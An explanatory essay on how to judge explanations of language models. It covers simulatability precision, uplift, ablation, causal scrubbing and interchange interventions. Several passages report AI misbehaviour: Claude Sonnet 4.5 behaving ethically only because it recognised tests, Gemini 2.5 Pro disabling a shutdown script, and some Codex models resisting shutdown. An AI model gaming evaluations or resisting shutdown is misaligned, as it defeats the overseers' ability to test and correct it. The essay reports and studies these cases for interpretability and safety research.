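*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a model whether dolphins swim. If the model answers "yes" and explains that "all aquatic animals swim", the user will expect it to say that starfish swim too.

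Suppose a researcher writes ten further questions. The explanation implies that the model will answer "yes" to six of them, which ask whether sharks, squid, seals, eels, starfish and barnacles swim. It doesn't cover the other four, such as whether camels swim or whether dolphins are fish, so they don't affect its precision. If the model says "yes" for the first four animals and "no" for starfish and barnacles, precision is 4/6, or about 67%. The model is right about starfish, but its answer still counts against the explanation, because precision measures whether the explanation fits the model's answers, not whether those answers are correct.

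An explanation could achieve high precision by covering very little. "Dolphins swim because they are dolphins" is a safe thing to say, but it settles almost nothing except questions about dolphins. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure *simulation generality*, which is one minus the average similarity $\alpha$ between pairs of settled inputs:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{\substack{x',x'' \in C^* \\ x' \neq x''}} \alpha(x', x'')$$

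One of the three similarity measures divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across both, leaving out common words such as "do". "Do sharks swim?" and "Do squid swim?" share one word out of three, as does every other pair of the six questions, so generality is 1 − 1/3, also about 67%.

Chen and colleagues never test an explanation on the input that it explains, because the explanation may state the output, and an observer could then "predict" the output by reading it. They also had to tell annotators how broadly to apply an explanation. One model compared average lifespans to explain why a monkey would not outlive a human. Some annotators thought this explanation settled whether turtles can outlive sharks, and others did not. So the instructions asked whether the explanation logically implies an answer, and allowed annotators to fill gaps with common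 knowledge.

That last allowance makes an explanation's precision score depend on the observer's knowledge as well as on the explanation. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, an observer who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect it to say that pigs can. A model that wrongly believes pigs are not omnivores will say they cannot. That answer is consistent with the explanation but lowers its precision score.

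### What the 2023 study found

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two long-outdated OpenAI models, on yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The models also wrote ten new questions for each explanation, and the explanations implied an answer to 58.7% of them. People recruited online then predicted the models' answers, with an average precision of about 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing. In one case, GPT-4 said a bacon sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries rarely eat pork, but then denied that pork belly would be hard to find there.

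In a second task, the models had to choose the better of two replies to a post, and precision was higher, at 85% to 93%. GPT-4 replaced the human observers in this task, so the two tasks are hard to compare.

To check the method, the researchers took questions the model had answered correctly and made it explain the opposite answer. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can at least detect a very bad explanation. They had also expected explanations to be more precise if the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, because the reasoning could then influence the answer, but they found no clear difference.

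People rated how plausible each explanation was, and their ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Agreement between raters was 0.388, so noise in their judgements does not explain the near-zero correlation. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued that human ratings should not count as evidence of faithfulness. This experiment suggests that such ratings are also poor evidence of predictive value, at least for these models, and that training a model to write explanations people like may not help anyone predict what it will do.

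Precision also depends on which new inputs someone chooses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their question-writing models probably missed many relevant inputs, and recommend that users choose the ones they care about. Their method does not require changing one factor at a time, so an explanation like the postcode rule could score well.

For open-ended tasks such as summarising news, no observer could predict the exact wording of an output. Limpijankit and colleagues instead let the observer infer a set of acceptable outputs, and a prediction succeeds if the model's output is in that set. In practice, they split an explanation into small claims, such as "the summary should include the key event", and count how many are true of the new summary.

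### Subtracting what the observer already knew

Judging whether a precision of 80% is good requires knowing how well the observer would have done without the explanation. *Uplift* is a predictor's accuracy with an explanation minus its accuracy without it.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measure it in two phases. In the first, a predictor $P$ sees the original input $x$, the model's answer $y$ and a new input $x_{\text{cf}}$, and predicts the model's answer to the new input. In the second, it also sees the explanation $e$:

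$$\hat{y}^{(1)} = P(x, y, x_{\text{cf}}), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)} = P(x, y, e, x_{\text{cf}})$$

Scoring both sets of predictions against the model's real answers gives

$$\Delta = \text{Score}^{(2)} - \text{Score}^{(1)}$$

In the swimming example, a predictor who knows some zoology and expects the model to be right would correctly predict all six of the model's answers without any explanation. If the predictor then reads "all aquatic animals swim" and believes it, the score drops to four out of six. The explanation therefore has a precision of 67% and an uplift of minus 33 percentage points.

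Hong and Roth used 1,204 pairs of questions about short encyclopedia passages, with a language model as the predictor. One question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. Without an explanation, the predictor predicted that the model would give a date. When given the model's reasoning on an earlier question, which mentioned the mismatch, it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

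This example also shows how uplift can mislead, because the reasoning contained a fact about the passage that would help to predict any competent model's answers. Hong and Roth tested for this by giving the predictor one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers. Reasoning from a Llama model improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points, and of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from information about the task. A fair test of how well an explanation explains a particular model needs to measure how much it helps to predict other models, as well as comparing predictions made with and without it.

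Hong and Roth claim only that uplift measures how useful an explanation is. They say an explanation can improve predictions and still differ from the model's algorithm, so their work supports using predictive success to judge whether an explanation is useful, but not whether it is true.

### The pragmatic programme

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced a change of direction. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but now wanted to judge its work by results on what it calls proxy tasks.

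A *proxy task* is an objective task on today's models that shows whether researchers are making progress towards a goal they cannot yet test directly. The team calls that goal a North Star, and wants it to contribute to a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). For example, if researchers want to stop future models from behaving differently during tests, a suitable proxy task is to find a current model that does this and try to suppress the behaviour.

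Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests. It had become good at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers recorded how the model's activations differed between a prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted that difference while the model ran, it showed misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases. The researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

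The team's experience also counted against complete reverse-engineering. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a short list of active features. Researchers usually measured progress by how accurately such a network could reconstruct the activations from a list of a given length. The error went down but never came close to zero, and nobody could say how useful a smaller error was. The team learned more when it tried to use the features. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built from them would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of input, but this turned out to be mostly false. The features did help researchers discover things they had not thought to look for. Reverse-engineering also faced other obstacles, such as self-repair, where a network compensates for a part that researchers have disabled and so obscures what the part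 normally does.

The team holds that researchers should derive a falsifiable prediction from their explanation and test it, and that the prediction should not be purely about interpretability concepts. It considers a statement that some feature "represents" test awareness weaker evidence than a demonstration that steering the model with test-related activations changes how often the model resorts to blackmail. The team also no longer believes that methods that examine a model's internals are inherently more rigorous than methods that do not.

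Its main example is a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model complied every time. This is strong evidence against the idea that Gemini was determined to survive, but it does not rule out a weaker tendency to resist that a clear order can override. The researchers also mention that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

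The programme only partly fits the predictive view, because its tests include changes to activations and it treats success as evidence that an explanation is true. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that objective tasks help researchers find true insights because it is easy to fool oneself without them, and that the choice of North Star, or guiding goal, makes those insights useful.

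### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it, and Google DeepMind applies this to its own programme. A lie detector that responds only to open admissions such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss any deception that a model had planned carefully.

Simulatability scores are open to the same problem. Chen and colleagues suggest training models directly to raise these scores. Such training might make a model's explanations more accurate, but it might also produce explanations that help people predict the model's behaviour only in easy cases. It could even change the model's behaviour to fit its explanations, which would make them true but would not show why the model had behaved as it did before.

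The team recommends that researchers keep looking for flaws in their own proxies, test them on different kinds of input and replace any that no longer track the North Star. This is sensible, but it is hard to know when a proxy has failed if the goal concerns models that do not exist yet. The team points out a possible flaw even in the Sonnet result, though it doubts that the problem occurred. The subtracted activations might have contained something related to misalignment, in which case the intervention would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it.

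Four days after the announcement, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal of understanding networks fully in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He argues, first, that some hypotheses, such as whether a model is scheming, are hard to distinguish by looking at behaviour. He compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals a little and can mislead, whereas a proper debugger shows at once which assumptions were wrong. Second, future AI will probably differ a lot from today's, and people who know why a safety method works have some chance of foreseeing when it will stop working. He likens working without that knowledge to fixing broken software by switching settings until it runs.

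The Sonnet case supports Gao's point about behaviour, because the model's outputs in the tests were perfect. A defender of the predictive view can reply that "Sonnet 4.5 is well behaved" predicted the model's behaviour outside tests poorly, and so was a poor explanation by that view's standard. That is correct, but it is little practical help to testers who have no inputs that the model reliably treats as real.

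Gao also denies that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values calculated from an explanation and measure how much worse the model performs. They can also disable everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. A well-known 2022 circuit for one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. Gao reports that his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But his team trained new models to be easier to interpret, so the comparison with circuits in ordinary models is uneven. He also concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised.

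One reader commented on Gao's essay that full understanding is unattainable because a capable AI contains far more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. The reader added that if the aim is only to be more reliable than the pragmatic methods, it is unclear why it should be called ambitious. Another reader agreed with Gao, arguing that models may learn to hide a warning sign if developers optimise against it, and that a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

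Google DeepMind wants reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several, and wants researchers to judge it by what it achieves on tasks. Gao's tests are predictions too, about what the model will output after researchers replace or disable some of its parts. He and the pragmatists disagree mainly about which predictions an explanation has to get right.

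## The view that an explanation must predict the effects of interventions

On a third view, an explanation is correct to the extent that it predicts the effects of changes both to a model's input, such as a different word, and to its internals, such as a different activation halfway through the network. This view therefore rejects the choice between mechanists, who want an explanation to describe what happens inside a model, and predictivists, who want it to forecast what the model will do.

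### What would happen if things were different

The view comes from the philosopher James Woodward. Woodward (1997) argues that explaining an outcome means tracing what it depends on. People must be able, in principle, to use the relation between the explanation and the outcome to change the outcome. The relation must also be *invariant*, meaning that it stays the same while other things change.

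Hitchcock and Woodward count a change as an intervention only if any effect it has on the outcome comes through the thing it is meant to change. Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand meets this condition. Lowering the air pressure also moves the needle, but it could cause a storm in some other way, so we could learn nothing about the needle's effect from a storm that followed.

Woodward (2000) allows an invariant relation to have exceptions or to hold only within limits, so it need not be a law. This suits trained networks, where a rule about how a model adds may hold for two-digit sums but fail for ten-digit ones.

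The explanation that Haiku "carried the one" when adding 36 and 59 implies answers to several questions of this kind. If the 59 were a 52, Haiku would output 88. If someone deleted the carry inside the network, the tens digit would be one too low, and Haiku would output 85. The predictive view, in its pure form, tests only the first answer. Woodward's theory treats both as answers to the same sort of question and requires the explanation to get both right.

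Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, build on Woodward's theory to define when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network. Researchers can already read every weight and activation, but they lack a short account that is true to those details and not a "just-so" story. In this framework, ordinary behavioural tests are the case where the explanation has only two variables, the input and the output. The explanation "Haiku carried the one" adds a third variable, the carry, so it needs a test there too.

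Three well-known ways to carry out such tests are to remove parts of the model, to scramble whatever should be irrelevant if the explanation is correct, and to swap a value from one run into another.

### Removing parts of the model

When GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task *indirect object identification*. One simple method is to find the names, drop any that occurs twice and output the remaining one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) claimed in *Interpretability in the Wild* that GPT-2 small uses this method, and that 26 of its 144 attention heads carry out most of it. (Each attention layer has several heads, which move information between tokens in different ways.) Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others pass this information on and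 reduce attention to "John". Heads called name movers then copy the name that still has attention, "Mary", to the output.

To test this claim, Wang and colleagues used *ablation*, which means disabling parts of a model to see what changes. The crudest form sets a part's output to zero, an arbitrary value that may disrupt later parts of the network that rely on the usual one. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps information about the grammar.

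They measured performance by the *logit difference*. A logit is the raw score that a network gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is Mary's score minus John's. For the whole model $M$, the average difference over many such sentences, $F(M)$, was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. $F(C)$ is the average difference after the researchers ablate every head outside the circuit $C$. They set three criteria.

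*Faithfulness* requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the whole model, so this gap should be small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The gap was 0.46, so the circuit alone reached 87% of the model's performance. This measures a kind of behavioural faithfulness, because it compares outputs. It compares averages, so it could hide differences on particular sentences.

*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same parts. For every set of parts $K$ in the circuit, this gap should be small:

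$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If a model contains two identical circuits, each sufficient for the task, a researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness. But when she removes that circuit, the model still does the task using the other one, while her explanation, which includes only the removed circuit, predicts that the model will fail.

*Minimality* requires every part to matter. For each part $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other parts such that, once $K$ is gone, removing $v$ as well makes a large difference:

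$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ is included because a model can contain backups. If a model has two identical circuits, removing part of one has no effect unless the other is also removed.

GPT-2 small has backups of this sort. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the name began copying it. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

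The completeness test was much harder to pass than the faithfulness test. A smaller circuit without the backups had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46, but it did clearly worse when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups. The full circuit passed those two tests. But when the researchers searched for the sets of heads whose removal would produce the largest gaps, they found some with a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference. The explanation therefore leaves out something important, and most of these sets had no obvious interpretation. On minimality, each part had an effect of at least 1% of the model's logit difference, which is a low threshold. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later turned such criteria into statistical tests and found two published circuits that could lose 20% of their connections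 with little effect.

The circuit also includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left all the multilayer perceptrons running, and when they did knock out every one after the first layer, the model could not do the task.

The explanation did predict something about new inputs. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, repeating the other name should cause errors. The researchers inserted a middle sentence in which Mary had a good day, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23% of cases, compared with under 1% for the original sentences. When the middle sentence was about John instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

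### Scrambling whatever should not matter

An explanation also implies that many changes inside the model would not affect its behaviour. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a way to test this. If an explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before when researchers replace, all at once, every activation that the explanation treats as irrelevant or interchangeable.

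Suppose a small network reads three numbers and says whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C does nothing useful. The test runs as follows:

1. Pick an input, say (5, 6, 7).
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each part that matters, pick another input on which that part should give the same result. For A, (8, 0, 4) will do, because 8 is also greater than 3.
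3. Compute A's activation from the new input. Where A also receives the second and third numbers, take those from a random input, since A should not use them.
4. Replace C's activation with one from a random input.
5. Run the network on this patchwork, repeat with many inputs and compare its average performance with normal.

To test the claim that a part of a model doesn't matter, Redwood Research replaces the part's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen real input. The claim usually means that the part carries no relevant information about the current input, and the replacement removes that information while keeping the activation within its normal range. Setting the activation to zero tests the stronger claim that the model could do without the part altogether.

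The explanations that Redwood Research tested fell short. One concerned a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. The scores were scaled so that 100% is the model's normal performance and 0% is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled. An explanation of which three heads matter scored 88% with details about two of them, 84% with details about only the third, and 72% with details about all three. A more specific explanation permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail.

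The other concerned *induction*, in which a model that has seen B follow A expects B again the next time A appears. The simple account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35% of its performance. The researchers raised the score to 86% by letting the model compare three tokens in a row instead of one and by adding several more routes for information.

A false explanation can get a high score. If the first numbers over 3 in the test data happen to be exactly the odd ones, "A checks whether the number is greater than 3" and "A checks whether it is odd" permit the same replacements and get the same score. Errors can also cancel out. Some heads in GPT-2 small make the right name less likely. Scrambling heads like these helps the model, so an explanation that ignores them may get a better score than it deserves.

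Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that its main contribution had been negative results, which led his team to give up interpretability research. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and thinks researchers who use a model's internals should judge their methods by performance on practical tasks. This view is close to the pragmatic programme, but Shlegeris reached it through a demanding test of mechanism.

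### Swapping a value between two runs

A simple algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network when the two respond alike to matching interventions. Geiger and colleagues test for this with the *interchange intervention*, which copies an internal value from one run into another.

Take a task with four inputs, in which the answer is true if the two pairs agree about whether their members are equal:

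$$y = \big((x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)\big)$$

The obvious algorithm first computes a value for the left pair (equal or not), then one for the right pair, and then compares them. Suppose a network gets every answer right and a researcher thinks that a certain group of its activations holds the left value. She can test this in four steps:

1. Run the network on a *base* input, (A, A, B, C). The left pair is equal and the right pair is unequal, so the output is false.
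2. Run it on a *source* input, (D, E, F, F), whose left pair is unequal, and save the activations in the group.
3. Work out what the algorithm would do with the base input if its left value came from the source. Left is now unequal and right is still unequal, so the two agree and the output is true.
4. Run the network on the base input again, insert the saved activations and see whether its output changes from false to true.

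If it does, the network passes this swap, but it would also pass if the group held only the identity of $x_1$. Inserting D would then make the network compare D with A, find the left pair unequal and output true, as the algorithm predicts. A source such as (D, D, F, G) would expose the mistake. Its left pair is equal, so the algorithm predicts no change, but the network would still compare D with A and switch to true.

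In real networks, the value may not have its own neurons. Researchers therefore need an *alignment map*, a function that matches parts of the network's activations to variables of the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a reversible function $\phi$ that maps a layer's activations $h$ to new coordinates $z = \phi(h)$, some of which represent the variable $V$.

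For example, if two neurons hold a value in their sum, $\phi$ can turn their activations into a sum and a difference. Activations of 1 and 2 become a sum of 3 and a difference of −1. If the source run has a sum of 7, the researcher replaces the 3 with 7, keeps the difference at −1 and converts back to get activations of 3 and 4, which changes only the value held in the sum.

*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. For $n$ pairs of a base $b_i$ and a source $s_i$,

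$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[N(b_i;\, z_V \leftarrow z_V(s_i)) = A(b_i;\, V \leftarrow V(s_i))\big]$$

Here $N$ is the network's output and $A$ is the algorithm's, each on the base input after the value from the source input replaces the value from the base input. If $N$ and $A$ match on 90 of 100 swaps, IIA is 90%.

That figure should be compared with a baseline. If left pairs are equal half the time, the algorithm predicts no change for about half of all swaps. Swapping a group of activations that the network never uses changes nothing, so that group would score about 50%. The group that holds only $x_1$ would also score about 50%.

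Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong alignments may get a low score and miss a causal structure that is really there. A high score is also open to doubt, because Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted alignment maps can match any network to any algorithm.

### Mechanism and behaviour depend on each other

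All these tests change something inside the model and then look at its outputs. Wang and colleagues scored their circuit by its preference for the right name, Redwood Research used the model's performance, and IIA counts correct outputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) use this fact to argue that the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural approaches is misleading at best.

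They also give behaviour two other roles in the search for mechanisms. First, it provides the thing to be explained. Nobody would have looked for a circuit that picks out "Mary" if the model had not reliably done so. Second, it narrows down the candidates, because a model's responses to odd cases and its patterns of breakdown can be typical of a particular algorithm. Qwen3-4B's carrying errors, which clustered where the carried value was close to a whole number, are evidence of this second kind.

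Williams and colleagues argue that intervention also depends on explanation, because a mechanistic explanation shows which components produce a behaviour and so how someone might change it. They would judge a division of a network into parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They expect different purposes to favour different divisions, and they reject the idea that a network has one true division.

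This argument is convincing about research practice, but it proves less than it may seem to. Researchers do not have to score internal tests on outputs. When Lindsey and colleagues weakened Haiku's last-digit features, they could see without looking at the answer that the "near 92" features stayed mostly unchanged. When a test does use the output, the output can be evidence about what happened inside the model, which is compatible with the mechanist's claim that the explanation is about the mechanism.

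### Which claims need which evidence

Intervention results are also easy to overstate. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models into three levels, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence from a lower level cannot establish a claim at a higher one. The paper's example is a model that refuses harmful requests unless a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak) gets past its training.

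| Level | Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A classifier can predict refusals from a layer's activations | People can read refusal off this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
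| Counterfactual | For one jailbroken prompt, a particular change would have made the model refuse | The change would have caused refusal in that run | The same change works on other prompts |

A strong association can be a poor guide to the effects of an intervention. Joshi and colleagues note that classifiers could read parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the language model BERT with over 97% accuracy. When other researchers removed the information that such classifiers use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

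Activation patching belongs to the middle level. It can show that changing a part of the model is enough to change the output, on average over the prompts tested. Researchers often call that part "the mechanism", which implies that the model needs it and that no other part could play the same role. Joshi and colleagues point out that patching doesn't establish either claim. For example, the name movers in GPT-2 small normally supply the answer, but the model can still produce it without them.

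For claims about activations, the top level may be easier to reach than Joshi and colleagues suggest. They say that a counterfactual about a single run requires a model of the hidden factors behind that run. Many of those factors are unknown for a patient or an economy, but a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with the same weights, change one activation and see what would have happened. Claims about concepts are harder to establish. To show that the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, a researcher must first find out which activations amount to recognising harm.

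In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that 53.5% used wording that could imply more than the evidence supported, or 47% if they excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit". A language model made the first judgements under human oversight. Seven models repeated them and agreed only moderately (0.56 for the strength of a claim, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The scheme is also hard to apply consistently. The study's instructions put causal scrubbing on the top level, while another passage lists it among methods that give evidence for the middle level. Joshi and colleagues say the figure measures loose wording and should not count as evidence that the findings are wrong.

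Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that "validation is not identification". They audited ten papers and found that the papers similarly supported causal claims with scores for faithfulness, completeness or the effects of ablation. None had a section on the assumptions that would make those scores sufficient.

### What a mechanist would say

A mechanist can welcome all these tests and still deny that passing them makes an explanation true. The name movers copied "Mary" to the output in the ordinary run. When the researchers knocked them out, the output barely changed. Someone who equated the truth about the name movers with that result would conclude that they hardly matter.

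An interventionist can reply that this was the wrong experiment for the question. Wang and colleagues also ran a more precise one, *path patching*, in which they changed only a name mover's direct effect on the output and kept the other heads from changing in response. The preference for the right name then fell sharply. Interventions can therefore reveal the role of the name movers, provided that they prevent the backups from compensating.

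Interventionists also don't have to equate an explanation's truth with the results researchers have obtained. On Woodward's theory, an explanation is true if it correctly predicts the effects of a whole range of possible interventions, of which researchers have carried out a sample. For example, the explanation "I carried the one" would be false of Haiku even if nobody had traced how it computed the sum.

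The mechanist may still want to know why the interventions have the effects they do. A glass would break if someone dropped it because of how its molecules hold together. With a glass or a brain, that is a good reason to look beneath the pattern of effects. With a network, what lies beneath is the weights and the arithmetic, which researchers already have in full. They need a correct summary of these, and it is hard to see how a summary could correctly predict the effect of every change to the steps it describes and still misdescribe those steps.

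The mechanist has a stronger argument about the alignment map. An explanation makes predictions about a network only after someone has specified which activations stand for "the carry". If a convoluted enough map can make a false explanation pass the tests, then we need a reason besides the test results to reject that map, and the mechanist will say the reason is that the network doesn't really store the carry that way.

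### What a predictivist would say

A predictivist can object that many of these interventions create states that never occur in use, and that an explanation shouldn't have to predict what happens in them. No user will ever give GPT-2 small a sentence that switches off its name movers. In Redwood Research's final test of the bracket model, a single run combined activations from up to 51 different inputs, and there may be no string of brackets that would produce the same combination.

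One answer is that developers do put models into such states. Anthropic's researchers altered Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting the activations linked to being tested. They wanted to know how the altered model would behave, and they could not have learned this from a record of its normal outputs. The same is true for anyone who plans to edit a model or remove part of it.

Interventions can also distinguish between explanations that agree on every input so far but will disagree on a later one. Joshi and colleagues make this point against the pragmatic programme. They argue that success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. Their example is a set of classifiers, built on sparse autoencoder features, that did well on familiar data and failed when the data changed. A predictivist could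 answer that more varied inputs would also have revealed the problem. They often do, as the trick with the repeated name suggests, but only if someone thinks of the right inputs.

The objection has some force, because an artificial state can mislead researchers. The backup heads copy the name only after the name movers are gone, so a researcher who studied only the damaged model would misunderstand how the intact one works. Joshi and colleagues warn that the effect of a patch may reflect the researcher's choice of source and strength.

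Woodward requires a relation to hold only over some range of changes, so an interventionist can let the range depend on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know why GPT-2 small ordinarily outputs "Mary" should favour interventions that keep the network close to its normal states. An engineer who plans to delete the name mover heads needs to know what the backup heads will do without them. A user who will never change the weights may need only predictions of outputs, as long as she does not also claim that the model finds the answer by dropping the repeated name.

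## Does behaviour reveal the mechanism?

Suppose a user has watched GPT-2 small complete thousands of sentences about Mary and John, and the rule "drop the repeated name" has predicted every output. She has good reason to expect the rule to work again. But other procedures could have produced the same outputs, so she cannot yet say that the model follows this one. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, which means that the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. More outputs would eliminate some of those explanations, but whether they could eliminate all but one depends on what she already knows about them.

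### Machines that have agreed so far

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore published "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines", a paper about machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from one state to another, and the machine produces outputs as it runs. An experimenter can choose the inputs and record the outputs but cannot open the machine.

Suppose a box has one button and a display, and the display shows 0 after each of the first 1,000 presses. The box may have a single state and always show 0, or it may have 1,001 states, count the presses and show 1 on the 1,001st.

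Moore proved that this problem is general. For any machine and any experiment on it, other machines exist that would have given the same results. Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, explains why. The rule an experimenter works out from her records may be the whole rule of a small machine or only part of the rule of a larger one. She can therefore show that the machine has at least a certain number of states, but not that it has no more. Fields adds that scientists can still build models and test them further, but the theorem means they cannot treat a model as complete.

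The theorem applies to Moore's machines, which are strictly deterministic, as Phillips notes in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, but the probabilities are fixed for a given prompt, so this condition matters little. A more important condition is that the experimenter does not know how many states the machine has. If she knew that the box had at most 1,000, then 1,000 zeros would be conclusive, because by then the box must have returned to an earlier state and will only repeat itself. Developers know the size of their models, so a limit exists for language models too, but it is far too large to help. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of just ten tokens.

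Moore's rival machines behave differently from the original, and some further experiment would reveal the difference. His theorem is therefore about what anyone can conclude from a finite record. Two different mechanisms can also behave alike forever, though his theorem does not show this. For example, a box with two states that both show 0, and that switches between them at each press, behaves exactly like the one-state box however often anyone presses the button.

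Moore also found that an experimenter may be unable to determine which state a machine started in. *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a text on automata, describes his example of a machine in which, for any two states, some test can tell them apart, yet no experiment reveals the starting state. The inputs that separate one pair of states can send another pair to the same state, and the experimenter cannot return the machine to its starting state to try other inputs. Researchers who study language models do not have this difficulty, since they can rerun a model from the same starting point as often as they like.

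### A different representation with a different process

Psychologists in the 1970s disagreed about how the mind represents mental images. Some thought they were stored much like pictures, and others as lists of abstract statements. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not decide between them, because a change in the representation can always be offset by a change in the process that uses it.

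He divided a theory of the mind into three steps. An encoding process $E$ turns a stimulus $S$ into an internal representation, a process $T$ transforms it, and a decoding process $D$ turns the result into a response $R$:

$$R = D(T(E(S)))$$

Now let $f$ be a function that translates each representation in this theory into one of a different kind. A rival theory can use the translated representations if it changes its processes to match:

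$$E^* = f \circ E, \qquad T^* = f \circ T \circ f^{-1}, \qquad D^* = D \circ f^{-1}$$

Here $f^{-1}$ translates back, and $\circ$ means that the process on the right comes first. Putting the new steps together, each translation cancels the one before it:

$$D^*(T^*(E^*(S))) = D(f^{-1}(f(T(f^{-1}(f(E(S))))))) = D(T(E(S)))$$

Even two pocket calculators can both show 15 for 6 + 9 while computing it differently. One might store the numbers as decimal digits and add them by decimal rules. The other might store them as 0110 and 1001, add them by binary rules to get 1111, and convert that to decimal for the display.

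Anderson's example was an experiment in which people saw a rotated letter and had to say whether it was normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, they turn a grid of filled and empty squares a little at a time until the letter is upright. In the rival theory, they store statements about the letter's lines and angles, and repeatedly change the number for its orientation by a small amount. The steps in the two theories match, so both theories can predict the same response times if each step takes equally long in both. Pylyshyn had hoped that response times would help to establish strong equivalence between a program and a person, and this result makes them weaker evidence for it.

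The proof requires $f$ to be one-to-one, to have a computable inverse, and to match the two theories' representations of each stimulus. If the picture includes the letter's colour and the list of statements omits it, no such $f$ exists, and a question about colour might separate the theories. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. The fallacies he alleged included the assumption that an invertible function relates the states of rival theories. This is a fair objection to any claim that behaviour can never favour one representation over another, because the theorem guarantees a mimic only for theories that preserve the same distinctions.

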